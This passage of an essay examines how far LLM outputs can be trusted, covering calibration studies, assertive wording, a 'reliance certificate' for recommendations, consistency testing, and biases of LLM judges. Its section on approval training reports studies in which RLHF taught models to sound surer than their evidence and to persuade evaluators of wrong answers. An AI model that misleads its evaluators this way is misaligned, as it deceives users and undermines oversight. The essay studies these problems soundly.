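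The forecasts still helped to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures for which its forecast was at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use such forecasts to choose what to try first, but not to predict how many attempts will succeed. The ranking is also uncertain, since there were only nine successes and some were linked problems that the model solved with the same argument. Letting the model choose the problems doesn't justify the overconfident forecasts, because about 60% of problems chosen on the basis of a calibrated 60% forecast should still be resolved.

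Developers can train models to express better-calibrated confidence. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one obstacle is that a model whose stated confidence figures are all similar rarely produces others during training, so it can't learn when they would be rewarded. The paper's remedy, which improved calibration across 16 benchmarks, is to first train the model on confidence figures derived from its own repeated attempts at questions.

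### How assertive is the wording?

Few people ask a chatbot for a percentage, so the wording is usually the only sign of confidence they see. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) measures how assertive that wording is. Fourteen people rated the assertiveness of 800 texts, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and science writing, from 0 to 10. The researchers trained GPT-4o to predict these ratings, then applied it to GPT-4's explanations of whether political statements were true. The paper's measure of "internal certainty" is a form of stated confidence, because the researchers asked GPT-4 for a number and rescaled it to fit the model's accuracy on other statements.

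Assertiveness and the model's certainty had a rank correlation of only 0.3, where 1 would mean that they put the explanations in the same order. In a second sample, 467 Americans rated how assertive explanations were. Their ratings correlated at 0.59 with the automatic ones, which suggests that the automatic measure captures much of what people notice. The automatic ratings correlated at only 0.05 with the model's certainty.

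The study probably overstates the mismatch. For the second sample, GPT-4o rewrote each explanation into a more assertive version and a less assertive one, which changed the tone but not the certainty. Among the original versions, the correlation was 0.14. The paper's appendix describes the certainty score as the predicted probability that the political statement is true, with the most doubtful cases around 50%. If the correlations use that number unchanged, a firm and well-founded verdict of "false" also counts as a mismatch, because it combines high assertiveness with a low certainty score. Ghafouri and colleagues add that they tested whether the tone becomes more assertive as certainty rises, but not whether it is too assertive overall.

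*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared the wording of nine models from 2023 with their accuracy on multiple-choice questions with four options. The models were right 53% of the time when they expressed certainty and 32% of the time when they hedged. Their wording was therefore somewhat informative, but a model that says "I'm certain" should be right much more than 53% of the time. When the models weren't asked to express confidence, only 5% of their answers contained any sign of it. In a trivia game with 25 participants, people relied on plain answers ("The answer is") nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on expressions of certainty.

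A hedge may not have a stable meaning. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that the same phrase corresponded to substantially different levels of internal confidence on different sets of questions. A reader who has learned how much confidence a model's "probably" reflects in trivia answers can't assume that it reflects the same confidence in medical ones.

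Newer measures compare the level of assertiveness as well as its direction. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a language model to rate how decisive each step of another model's reasoning is, and compares the rating with an estimate of the reasoning model's confidence in that step. On short texts, the ratings correlated at 0.88 with human ratings. The final score averages over the range of confidence, which makes it harder for a usually confident model to score well by always sounding decisive.

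### Does confidence respond to evidence?

*Bayesian epistemology* treats beliefs as probabilities and has a rule for changing them. If $H$ is a claim and $E$ is new evidence, then

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid\neg H)}$$

Suppose a claim has a probability of 70%, so the odds are 7 to 3. A passage that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 7 to 1, a probability of 87.5%. A passage that is a third as likely to appear if the claim is true lowers the probability to about 44%, and one that is equally likely either way leaves it at 70%.

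In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o follow this pattern. They asked each question with no passage, with a sound explanation from the dataset, and with altered versions of that explanation. The table gives GPT-3.5's average stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Passage supplied with the question | Science: confidence | Science: accuracy | Maths: confidence | Maths: accuracy |
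|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 7.8% |
| Sound explanation | 94.3% | 84.1% | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| Conflicting version of the explanation | 82.7% | 57.2% | 93.1% | 2.3% |
| Sound explanation plus conflicting sentences | 94.5% | 84.7% | 94.9% | 77.7% |
| Explanation for a different question | 71.4% | 53.0% | 76.5% | 6.6% |
| Right answer reached by luck or bad reasoning | 83.5% | 85.4% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

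Sound explanations raised confidence, as they should. Irrelevant ones lowered both confidence and accuracy by about 14 points on the science questions, when they should have changed neither. Passages from an entirely different field had less effect, so the model may have treated a passage about another scientific topic as relevant to the question.

The results for the conflicting passages are harder to interpret. On the maths problems, these passages raised confidence from 74.0% to 93.1% while accuracy fell to 2.3%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models do not reliably lower their confidence when evidence counts against a belief. But they measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and that answer may have changed. If a model first answers 40, then reads a passage that supports 50 and answers 50 with high confidence, its confidence in 40 has presumably dropped, as a Bayesian's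 would if they trusted the passage. A proper test would ask for the probability of 40 before and after the model reads the passage.

The passages in the last row contained the right answer but poor grounds for it, such as a guess or a vague memory. On science questions, GPT-3.5 was as accurate with these passages as with the sound explanations, but its stated confidence was 11 points lower. That seems sensible, because someone relying on a vague memory should be less sure even when the memory is right. But ECE and the Brier score compare confidence with truth, so a model that matched its confidence to its grounds would sometimes do worse on both. On trivia questions with such passages, for example, GPT-3.5 stated 81.8% confidence and was right 97.1% of the time, which counts as underconfidence. GPT-3.5 did not consistently match its confidence to its grounds, since it stated 98.8% confidence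 in answers based on faulty maths.

### Does training for approval separate tone from evidence?

*The Polite Liar* argues that common training methods make models sound surer than their evidence justifies. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare answers, a separate *reward model* learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. If people prefer firm, complete answers to hedged ones, the language model learns to write firmly whether or not it has evidence. The paper likens the result to what Harry Frankfurt called *bullshit*. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter speaks without concern for whether what they say is true.

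On this argument, calibration is not enough. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, but writes "The answer is X" every time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its readers never see it. *The Polite Liar* therefore proposes comparing tone with evidence:

$$\Phi=\frac{E[\text{confidence}]}{E[\text{evidence support}]}$$

The numerator is the expected assertiveness of the output, and the denominator is how well evidence supports it. A value near 1 means that tone and evidence match, and a much higher value means that the output is too assertive. The paper describes measuring the denominator as an unsolved problem. The ratio could also hide mismatches between tone and evidence. If each expectation is an average over the claims in an output, a firm claim without evidence and a hedged claim with strong evidence can together give $\Phi=1$, although the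 tone is wrong for both. Comparing tone and evidence claim by claim would avoid this.

The paper contains no new experiments, but other studies support parts of its account. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously and had people rate the results. Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with perceived quality. The raters were evidently reacting to the tone, and not only to better answers that also sounded more assertive. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers' own checks found fewer. Zhou and colleagues also found a bias against expressions of uncertainty in the preference data that developers use for training.

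Reward models seem to pick up this bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that all the reward models it tested favoured answers with high stated confidence, and that models trained with RLHF were overconfident on all five datasets. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) comes closest to testing the cause. Training with an imperfect reward taught a model to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose much less than under the imperfect reward.

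That experiment supports the mechanism but undermines the paper's stronger claim that truth has no influence on training, since truth does matter if the reward includes it. Even the raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues marked answers down for factual errors, though less than for refusing to answer. Claude Opus 4.6's underconfidence on *ConfidenceBench* also shows that a commercial model's stated confidence need not be too high, though its ordinary prose might still be too firm. The studies of raters and reward models, from 2023 and 2024, help explain why models of that period sounded too sure, but developers have since changed how they train models.

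### Why calibration does not justify a single claim

Even if a model's numbers were perfectly calibrated and its wording matched them, a reader given a claim at 70% confidence would learn only that about 70% of the claims at that level are true. A model could achieve this calibration by attaching its average accuracy to every answer, which would give a guess the same number as a claim with excellent evidence.

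A model's measured calibration also depends on which claims the evaluator groups together, which is the generality problem again. Suppose a model makes 100 claims at 70% confidence, half about history and half about medicine. If 45 of the historical claims and 25 of the medical ones are true, the model is perfectly calibrated overall. But someone with a medical question sees 70% confidence on medical claims, only half of which are true.

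A reliabilist can still use a calibrated confidence level. If a model's claims of a given kind are nearly always true when it states 99% confidence, the reader has good reason to believe the next one. The high success rate justifies the belief, and calibration only makes the stated confidence a good guide to that rate. A model can be just as well calibrated when it states 30%, but that number is a reason to doubt the claim.

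A good success rate for a group is also not evidence about any one of its members. In another version of the package example in *The Polite Liar*, the model gives a range of three to five business days, "based on typical shipping times". If most packages take that long, the estimate could be well calibrated, but the model would give the same estimate for a package that the courier had already lost.

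## How can an output be judged when no correct answer is available?

Advice often can't be checked against an outcome the way a delivery estimate can be checked against the day the package arrives. Suppose a college student asks whether to buy a laptop or a tablet, and a model recommends the laptop. Accuracy and calibration scores both need a reference answer, which doesn't exist here, and the student will never find out how the other choice would have gone. An evaluator therefore has to look for other evidence, such as whether the recommendation changes when the question is varied.

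### Warrant as a range of contexts

The idea that a stronger epistemic position holds up in more circumstances comes from theories such as safety. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) builds a measure on this idea. It defines the *epistemic warrant* of a recommendation as the range of contexts in which the recommendation has support. As in Plantinga's theory, warrant comes in degrees, but the paper does not use it to define knowledge, because a recommendation may have no correct answer.

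The situation the user asks about is the *focal context*, here college students. A *refinement* is a narrower case within it, such as engineering students. An *extension* is either a wider context, such as students of all ages, or a related one, such as high-school students. A recommendation then has one of four categories of warrant:

- *None*: it lacks support in the focal context.
- *Conditional*: it has support in the focal context, but not in some reasonable refinement.
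- *Basic*: it has support in the focal context and every reasonable refinement, but not in some reasonable extension.
- *Strong*: it has support in the focal context, every reasonable refinement and every reasonable extension.

Users can tell from the category what to find out next. If the advice has conditional warrant, the student should check whether their own course is one of the exceptions. If it has basic warrant, the student can follow it but shouldn't pass it on to a younger brother, because a tablet suits small children better. That doesn't weaken the case for a laptop at college.

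### The reliance certificate

Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it from a model's behaviour. Their *reliance certificate* records the results of four tiers of tests. A model fails a tier if it switches to the other option even once, and the earliest tier it fails determines the category.

| Tier | What the evaluator does | Category if the model fails here |
|---|---|---|
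| Repetition | Asks the same question ten more times, with random sampling | None |
| Rewording | Swaps the options, asks which is worse instead of better, does both, or replaces a word with a close synonym | None |
| Narrower contexts | Asks about eight refinements | Conditional |
| Wider or related contexts | Asks about eight extensions | Basic |

A model that passes all four tiers gets strong warrant.

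Suppose the model recommends the laptop in all ten repetitions and again when the question lists the tablet first. Asked which is worse for college students, it answers "tablet", which expresses the same preference, so it passes the first two tiers. It then recommends the laptop for engineering students and six other narrower groups, but the tablet for illustration students. That one reversal gives the recommendation conditional warrant, whatever the model recommends in the wider contexts. If the model had recommended the laptop for all eight groups, a switch to the tablet for high-school students would have given the recommendation basic warrant.

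Because one reversal is enough to fail, the category depends on how many tests the evaluator runs. A model that picks the laptop 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of picking it ten times in a row ($0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$). An evaluator who runs too few tests can miss reversals. If a tenth of reasonable refinements would reverse the recommendation, eight chosen at random have a 43% chance of including none of them ($0.9^8\approx 0.43$). Vardi and Sedoc accept that gaps in coverage make warrant look stronger than it is, and suggest that people who know the field add their own variations. The certificate also records the number of tests and reversals in each tier, so a reader can see which contexts changed the advice.

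### Checking the categories against other evidence

Since no one can observe warrant, no one can check directly whether the certificate measures it. Vardi and Sedoc instead looked for patterns that should appear if it does. They wrote 100 two-option questions on 22 topics from public chat logs and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write the variations.

Eighteen people first compared 24 of the variations with the original questions, and most of them put 23 of the 24 in the intended tier. But they judged whether two questions covered equally broad situations, not whether the questions posed the same decision. "Managers" and "directors" may be equally broad groups and still call for different advice, so this check can't fully confirm that the rewordings left the decision unchanged.

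Another test used ten sets of four questions, one for each category. Experts wrote half of the sets and checked the rest. For all six models, the average category assigned never fell as the expected category rose, and a statistical test supported the upward trend for five. The exception was GPT-4.1 nano, which rated 36 of the 40 recommendations as having no warrant. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the experts' category most often, on 60% of the questions, compared with 25% if every question were given the same category.

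The experts had also named the better option for the 30 questions where they thought a recommendation deserved some warrant. Whenever a model's recommendation on one of these questions got a warrant above "none", it matched the experts' choice. This is the paper's best evidence that stable advice is good, though it comes from only ten sets of questions.

Vardi and Sedoc then compared the categories with human agreement on the 100 questions. About 21 people answered each one. If $n_1$ people chose one option and $n_2$ the other, agreement is

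$$c=\frac{|n_1-n_2|}{n_1+n_2}$$

A split of 15 to 5 gives 0.5. The reasoning is that people answering the laptop question may have different students in mind, and will disagree less if the same option is best for all those students. The table gives rank correlations.

| Model | Questions with no warrant | Questions with strong warrant | Correlation of warrant with human agreement | Correlation of warrant with stated confidence |
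|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 26 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 31 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78 | 9 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47 | 27 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 36 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 | 32 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Warrant rose with human agreement for all seven models, and the association was statistically significant for all but Llama 3.1 8B. It remained when Vardi and Sedoc controlled for how long people took to answer, a rough sign of how hard a question is.

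Most of this association comes from the rewording tests. Adding them to the repetition tests explained a further 7% to 21% of the variation in human agreement for six models. Narrower contexts added 5% to 10% for four models, and wider contexts added at most 3%, which was not significant for any model. The use of contexts distinguishes warrant from older measures of consistency, so the evidence is weakest for the most original part of the certificate. Vardi and Sedoc point out that no model gave basic warrant to more than 14 questions, which makes any effect of the last tier hard to detect.

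Human agreement also doesn't establish correctness. One question asked whether coal or solar has a greater environmental impact per unit of energy. Agreement was 0.273, which corresponds to a 14 to 8 split. Coal is far more harmful, so at least eight of the 22 people were wrong. Vardi and Sedoc don't equate the two and expected only an imperfect association. But the association could also arise because models learn from human writing. A model may stick to an option because it is popular, and people will agree on it for the same reason, whether or not it is the better choice.

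An evaluator could look up the answers to some of the 100 questions. For example, accident statistics can settle whether a motorcycle or a train is safer, and all seven models gave strong warrant to their recommendation on that question. Scoring such questions separately would have tested the certificate against known answers.

### Is the certificate better than asking for confidence?

Asking a model how confident it is takes one extra query, while a certificate takes about thirty. The two methods can give very different results. Vardi and Sedoc asked whether a musician is better off selling 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both stated 100% confidence but failed the certificate's repetition and rewording tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 stated only 45% confidence when choosing whether Spanish or Russian is the more useful language to learn,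 yet its choice passed every tier of tests.

Warrant and stated confidence together predicted human agreement better than stated confidence alone for all seven models, and the improvement was significant for five. It was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, where the share of variation explained rose from 16% to 35%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rose from 20% to 23%, which was not significant.

Squaring the correlations in the table shows that warrant alone explains about 17% of the variation in human agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while stated confidence alone explains 20% and 31%. For the most capable GPT and Claude models in the study, stated confidence therefore predicted human agreement slightly better than the certificate did, and it takes less work to obtain. However, the certificate can identify contexts in which the advice changes, such as when the user is an illustration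 student, and a confidence of 70% does not reveal such exceptions.

### Does stability show that a recommendation has support?

The repetition tier resembles *self-consistency* sampling, in which a developer draws many answers to one question and keeps the most common one. This improves accuracy, and developers now also use the level of agreement to judge whether an answer is right. The certificate uses repetition only to test a recommendation, and requires all the answers to agree.

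Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a weak sign of correctness on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course collected from GPT-4.1 models. On graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the full-size GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, though a few of the answer keys may be faulty. In a smaller check on the newer Claude Opus 4.7, 36% of high-agreement answers were wrong.

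Even when all of a model's sampled answers agree, they can be wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) sampled eight answers to each financial question. The small model Qwen3-8B gave the same answer all eight times on 82% of the questions. It was unanimous but wrong on 19% of all questions, so nearly a quarter of its unanimous answers were errors. Agreement still helps to separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85 in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026).

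The rewording tier comes from *metamorphic testing*, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998 for software whose correct output nobody knows. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), the tester stops asking what the right output is and asks how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a particular way. If a relation $R_i$ holds between the inputs, a relation $R_o$ should hold between the outputs:

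$$R_i(x_1,\dots,x_n)\Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, the model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, a tester knows before the tournament starts that one of the two forecasts is wrong. The paper reports similar contradictions in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board, which can't affect who is winning, changed the program's estimate of a player's chances by up to 69%.

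A contradiction between outputs proves that there is an error somewhere, but finding none is only weak evidence that the outputs are correct. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 560,000 tests for contradictions on three models that are now old. In roughly 27% of the tests, the model passed although its original answer was wrong. The paper's figures imply that about 37% of all the original answers were wrong, compared with 34% of those that passed, so passing hardly made an answer more likely to be right. Automatic comparison marked some valid answers as errors, which may hide part of the difference. It also produced false alarms, and only 62% of the failed tests that the researchers checked by hand revealed a real fault.

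Unlike metamorphic testing, the certificate doesn't treat every reversal as a defect. If a model recommends a laptop for college students and a tablet for illustration students, both recommendations may be right, and the reversal shows where the advice stops applying. Vardi and Sedoc don't regard every reversal in the first two tiers as a defect either, because when two options are about equally good, seeing the model alternate between them is useful to the user. None of the seven models' answers got a warrant on whether AI could more easily do the job of a software developer or a financial analyst, a question on which people split evenly.

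### A bias that never changes

The certificate cannot detect a bias that stays constant. A model that always favours job candidates from famous universities will recommend the same candidate in every repetition and every wording, for narrower and wider descriptions of the job, and the recommendation will get strong warrant. The tests do catch some simpler biases. Swapping the options exposes a model that prefers whichever comes first, which repetition can't do. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 settled on the same answer in every order for only 56% of the questions. Asking which option is worse exposes a model that names the same candidate whatever the question.

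Biases and mistakes about the content can go undetected by all of these checks. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) varied financial questions in ten ways and found that 60% of wrong answers were highly consistent. Of those consistent wrong answers, 77.7% were identical in every variation, which is nearly half of all the wrong answers.

Vardi and Sedoc accept that more testing won't correct a systematic error. They suggest that organisations first try a model on many different recommendations, to identify "stubborn" models that get strong warrant for everything. This would rule out a model that is stubborn about everything, but it would miss the model with the university bias as long as its recommendations about laptops and hotels changed.

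They also report that the certificates of more capable models came closer to the experts' categories. But greater capability may not solve the problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models get larger, their inconsistent errors become much rarer, while the errors they repeat in every sample stay as common or become more common.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) provides better evidence for using stability. It found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Because this finding compares forecasters with one another, it supports using consistency to choose a model more than using it to decide whether a particular recommendation deserves support.

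An evaluator could detect more biases by adding cases in which the recommendation *should* change. Many of the 191 relations that Cho and colleagues collected describe such cases, such as adding a negation to a question. For the hiring model, the evaluator could give the candidate from the famous university a much weaker record and check whether the model now recommends the other candidate. This is close to a test of sensitivity. Someone has to know when the advice should change, but that is often easier than knowing which of two good candidates to hire.

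### "Support" and "reasonable"

Vardi and Sedoc deliberately leave two central terms undefined. They treat *support* as a basic notion and don't specify what makes a refinement or extension *reasonable*. They defend this by citing Williamson and other philosophers who leave similar terms undefined. But they require evaluators to decide whether a variation is reasonable without considering whether the recommendation survives it.

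That requirement is sensible, and the paper's experiment meets it because the procedure for writing variations was fixed before the models were tested. In practice, however, "reasonable" variations were whatever Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote when told to make a question narrower or wider. When GPT-5.4 mini wrote the variations from revised instructions, the correlation between warrant and human agreement fell for all five models tested both ways, for example from 0.56 to 0.38 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The correlation remained significant for each model, so the general finding doesn't depend on one list of variations, but the category of a particular recommendation may.

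The missing account of support is a bigger gap. A safe belief has to remain true in similar situations. For Vardi and Sedoc, a warranted recommendation has to remain supported, but their certificate checks only that the recommendation stays the same. They justify the step from sameness to support with the comparisons with experts and human agreement, but neither comparison explains what support is. It could mean that the evidence favours the option, that experts would choose it, or that it serves the user's own interests, and these can differ.

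The choice matters when certificates disagree. The seven models' certificates covered all four categories on the question of whether labour costs or schedule delays matter more in estimating a project's cost. Vardi and Sedoc hold that warrant belongs to the recommendation, not the model, so if the models all chose the same option, at most one of those categories can be right. An organisation can agree on a list of reasonable variations in advance, but without an account of support it cannot tell which certificate to believe.

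## Can one language model vouch for another's output?

A second model might catch an error that the first one repeats every time. An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades language model output. Judges are popular partly because they are cheap. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) spent about $78 to have two judges score 2,000 responses, and estimated that human graders would have cost at least $5,000.

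An evaluator gives the judge a question and a claim and asks for a verdict, such as "correct" or "incorrect". For open-ended answers, the judge scores each one on a scale or picks the better of two. If the evaluator also supplies a reference answer or a cited page, the judge mainly has to compare two texts. Without either, it has to rely on what it learned in training, like the model it is grading, and its verdict may be no better informed than the claim.

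### Position, length and self-preference

A judge has *position bias* if its choice depends on which of two answers comes first, *length bias* if it favours longer answers whatever their quality, and *self-preference bias* if it favours answers it wrote.

Evaluators usually deal with position bias by asking the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped. Yang and colleagues gave 20 models pairs of roughly equal answers by other models and counted how often each judge picked a designated answer in both orders. A judge that ignored the order would pick it both times in about half of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 42% of them, DeepSeek-R1 in 11% and the small Llama 3.2 3B in 0.7%, which suggests that Llama's choice nearly always depended on the order. Length may bias judges even more than position does. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found this in judges that process images as well as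 text.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) points out that consistency checks like this one can't distinguish a biased verdict from a mistaken one, so its own tests start with correct verdicts and check whether a bias overturns them.

Yang and colleagues measured self-preference as the share of equal-quality pairs in which a model picked its own answer in both orders, minus the share for designated answers by other models. The difference ranged from −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to pick other models' answers, to +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three showed little difference.

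But two other language models decided which answers were equally good, and the rank correlation between their scores was only 0.66. If they missed a real difference in quality, a judge that picked its own answer because it was better would look biased. The subtraction also can't remove the effect of a preference for a format such as numbered lists, which would lead a judge to favour its own answers if it wrote them that way.

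Tasks with checkable answers avoid the first problem. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that models that solved more problems were also better judges, and that strong models mostly picked their own answers when those answers were right. But on a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in 86% of the cases where that answer was wrong and the other was right. Longer reasoning before the verdict made such choices less common.

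A language model acting as a judge may prefer its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, rather than because it is biased towards its own work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance of being the better one, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave the substitutes. Across four earlier experiments that they repeated, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

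A judge that accepts wrong answers to hard questions, whichever model wrote them, is impartial but still misses the errors. Using a different model as the judge removes any effect of a model's preference for its own output, but it doesn't fix this weakness.

### The semantic laundering argument

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) make a more basic objection in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*. In one of their examples, an agent considering a task calls a tool named "risk_expert", which passes the question to a second language model. That model returns "High risk". The agent's software files this text as a tool result, just as it would file a database record, and the agent treats it as an observation. Romanchuk and Bondar call this *semantic laundering* because a weakly supported claim gains a high status by passing through a trusted interface, without gaining any support along the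 way.

They define the warrant of a claim as the observations that ground it, together with the inference rules that lead from them to the claim. A step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new validated rule, meaning one that someone has externally established as correct, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. A more coherent argument for the same claim adds no warrant.

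Their main result rests on three assumptions about the software that runs the agent:

1. It treats the outputs of the agent and of its tools as interchangeable propositions.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. It lets propositions that a model generated influence whether it asserts a claim, qualifies it or refuses to make it.

Suppose the agent generates a claim and a tool passes it to a second model, which generates a verdict. The verdict counts as an observation under the second assumption, and it can raise the status of the claim under the third. Generated text then helps to justify other generated text, which Romanchuk and Bondar consider circular. They conclude that using a model as a judge is "structurally unsound" unless the software distinguishes the two kinds of proposition. Their argument does not depend on how good either model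 is, so they hold that a better judge would not help.

Their remedy is to label every tool by what it does:

| Class | What the tool does | Example | Can its result count as an observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Reports the state of something outside the system | A sensor or a database query | Yes |
| Computation | Transforms existing observations by fixed rules | Sorting or filtering records | Yes |
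| Generator | Produces new propositions | A language model | No |

The software then gives a generator's output weak status, however that output reached it. The claim "high risk" stays a hypothesis, and someone who later investigates a bad decision can see that no observation supported the claim.

This is a sensible precaution, but a label on the tool is not enough. An agent could write a guess into a database and retrieve it the next day through a query, which counts as an observer. A web search can return a page that a model wrote. The label has to stay with the claim wherever the software stores it.

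### Is judging by a model circular?

A second witness can support the first, even though both are giving the same type of evidence. Their agreement would be circular only if the second witness were relying on the first one's word. The proof shows that the first model's claim and the second model's verdict are both generated propositions, then concludes that "the same epistemic process" produced them. That doesn't follow if the two models make different errors.

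Romanchuk and Bondar also describe laundering as a Gettier problem built into software. The comparison is loose, because a Gettier belief is true and justified, while a laundered claim may be false and, on their account, is only labelled as justified.

A reliabilist would ask how often the claims a judge accepts are true. Romanchuk and Bondar reject this approach, denying that the quality of the component that produced a claim affects the claim's status. But they allow a sensor's reading to count as an observation, even though sensors also make random errors. An evaluator can compare a judge's verdicts with known answers, just as people can test a sensor against known values.

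Romanchuk and Bondar's definition of warrant seems to leave room for this. The results of testing the judge are new observations, and they could also establish a rule, such as "99% of the claims of this kind that this judge accepts are true". Although the judge's verdict is generated text, the rule is established externally. If nobody has tested the judge, there is no such rule, and Romanchuk and Bondar are right that the software shouldn't raise a claim's status just because a second model agreed with it.

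### How much a judge's acceptance adds

Suppose 80% of a model's claims are true. If a judge accepts a share $s$ of the true claims and a share $f$ of the false ones, the share of accepted claims that are true is

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{0.8\,s}{0.8\,s+0.2\,f}$$

Of 1,000 claims, 800 are true and 200 are false. The table compares three judges that each accept 95% (760) of the true claims.

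| Share of false claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are true | Share of all verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 98.7% | 95% |
| 40% | 80 | 90.5% | 88% |
| 100% | 200 | 79.2% | 76% |

Acceptance by the first judge cuts the chance that a claim is false from 20% to just over 1%. Acceptance by the second cuts it by about half. The third judge shares all the model's errors, so its acceptance doesn't support a claim, and the 40 claims it rejects are all true. In general, acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by $s/f$, so it counts in favour of a claim only if the judge accepts a larger share of true claims than of false ones.

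Replacing the second judge with the first removes seven-eighths of the false claims that get through, which contradicts the view that no improvement in the judge can help. But the third judge does what Romanchuk and Bondar fear, and no one could tell this from the verdicts alone. It accepts 96% of the claims, which without a reference would suggest that the model that made them is excellent.

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide, as the last column shows. The second judge is right 88% of the time, but a program that accepted everything would be right 80% of the time. Judges with the same accuracy can also err in opposite directions. In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language test, DeepSeek-R1 was too generous in 36 of the 47 cases where its error changed the verdict on whether an answer was correct. Another judge, POLLUX, was too harsh in 37 of 58 such cases.

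The figure of 40% is realistic for hard questions. Choi, Kuai and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026). On questions with images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of the correct answers and 40.2% of the wrong ones. Its overall accuracy of 70% implies that about 41% of all the answers it judged were correct, compared with about 60% of those it accepted. Its acceptance was therefore evidence that an answer was correct, although about two in five accepted answers were wrong.

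On text questions, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so accepting every answer would have done almost as well. Choi and colleagues calculate that estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy with this judge would require four times as many human-checked answers as checking a random sample by hand. The extra answers are needed to measure the judge's errors. Using a judge reduced the number of human checks for only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and model on text questions, and for none on questions with images.

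### Do different models make different errors?

If two models' errors were unrelated, a false claim from one would rarely get past the other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. Suppose a judge model accepts only answers that match its own. If it is also wrong on half the questions that the first model gets wrong, at that rate it will accept 30% of the first model's wrong answers ($0.5\times 0.6$).

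When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grading model, especially those from the same developer. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong when the grading model's answer was wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

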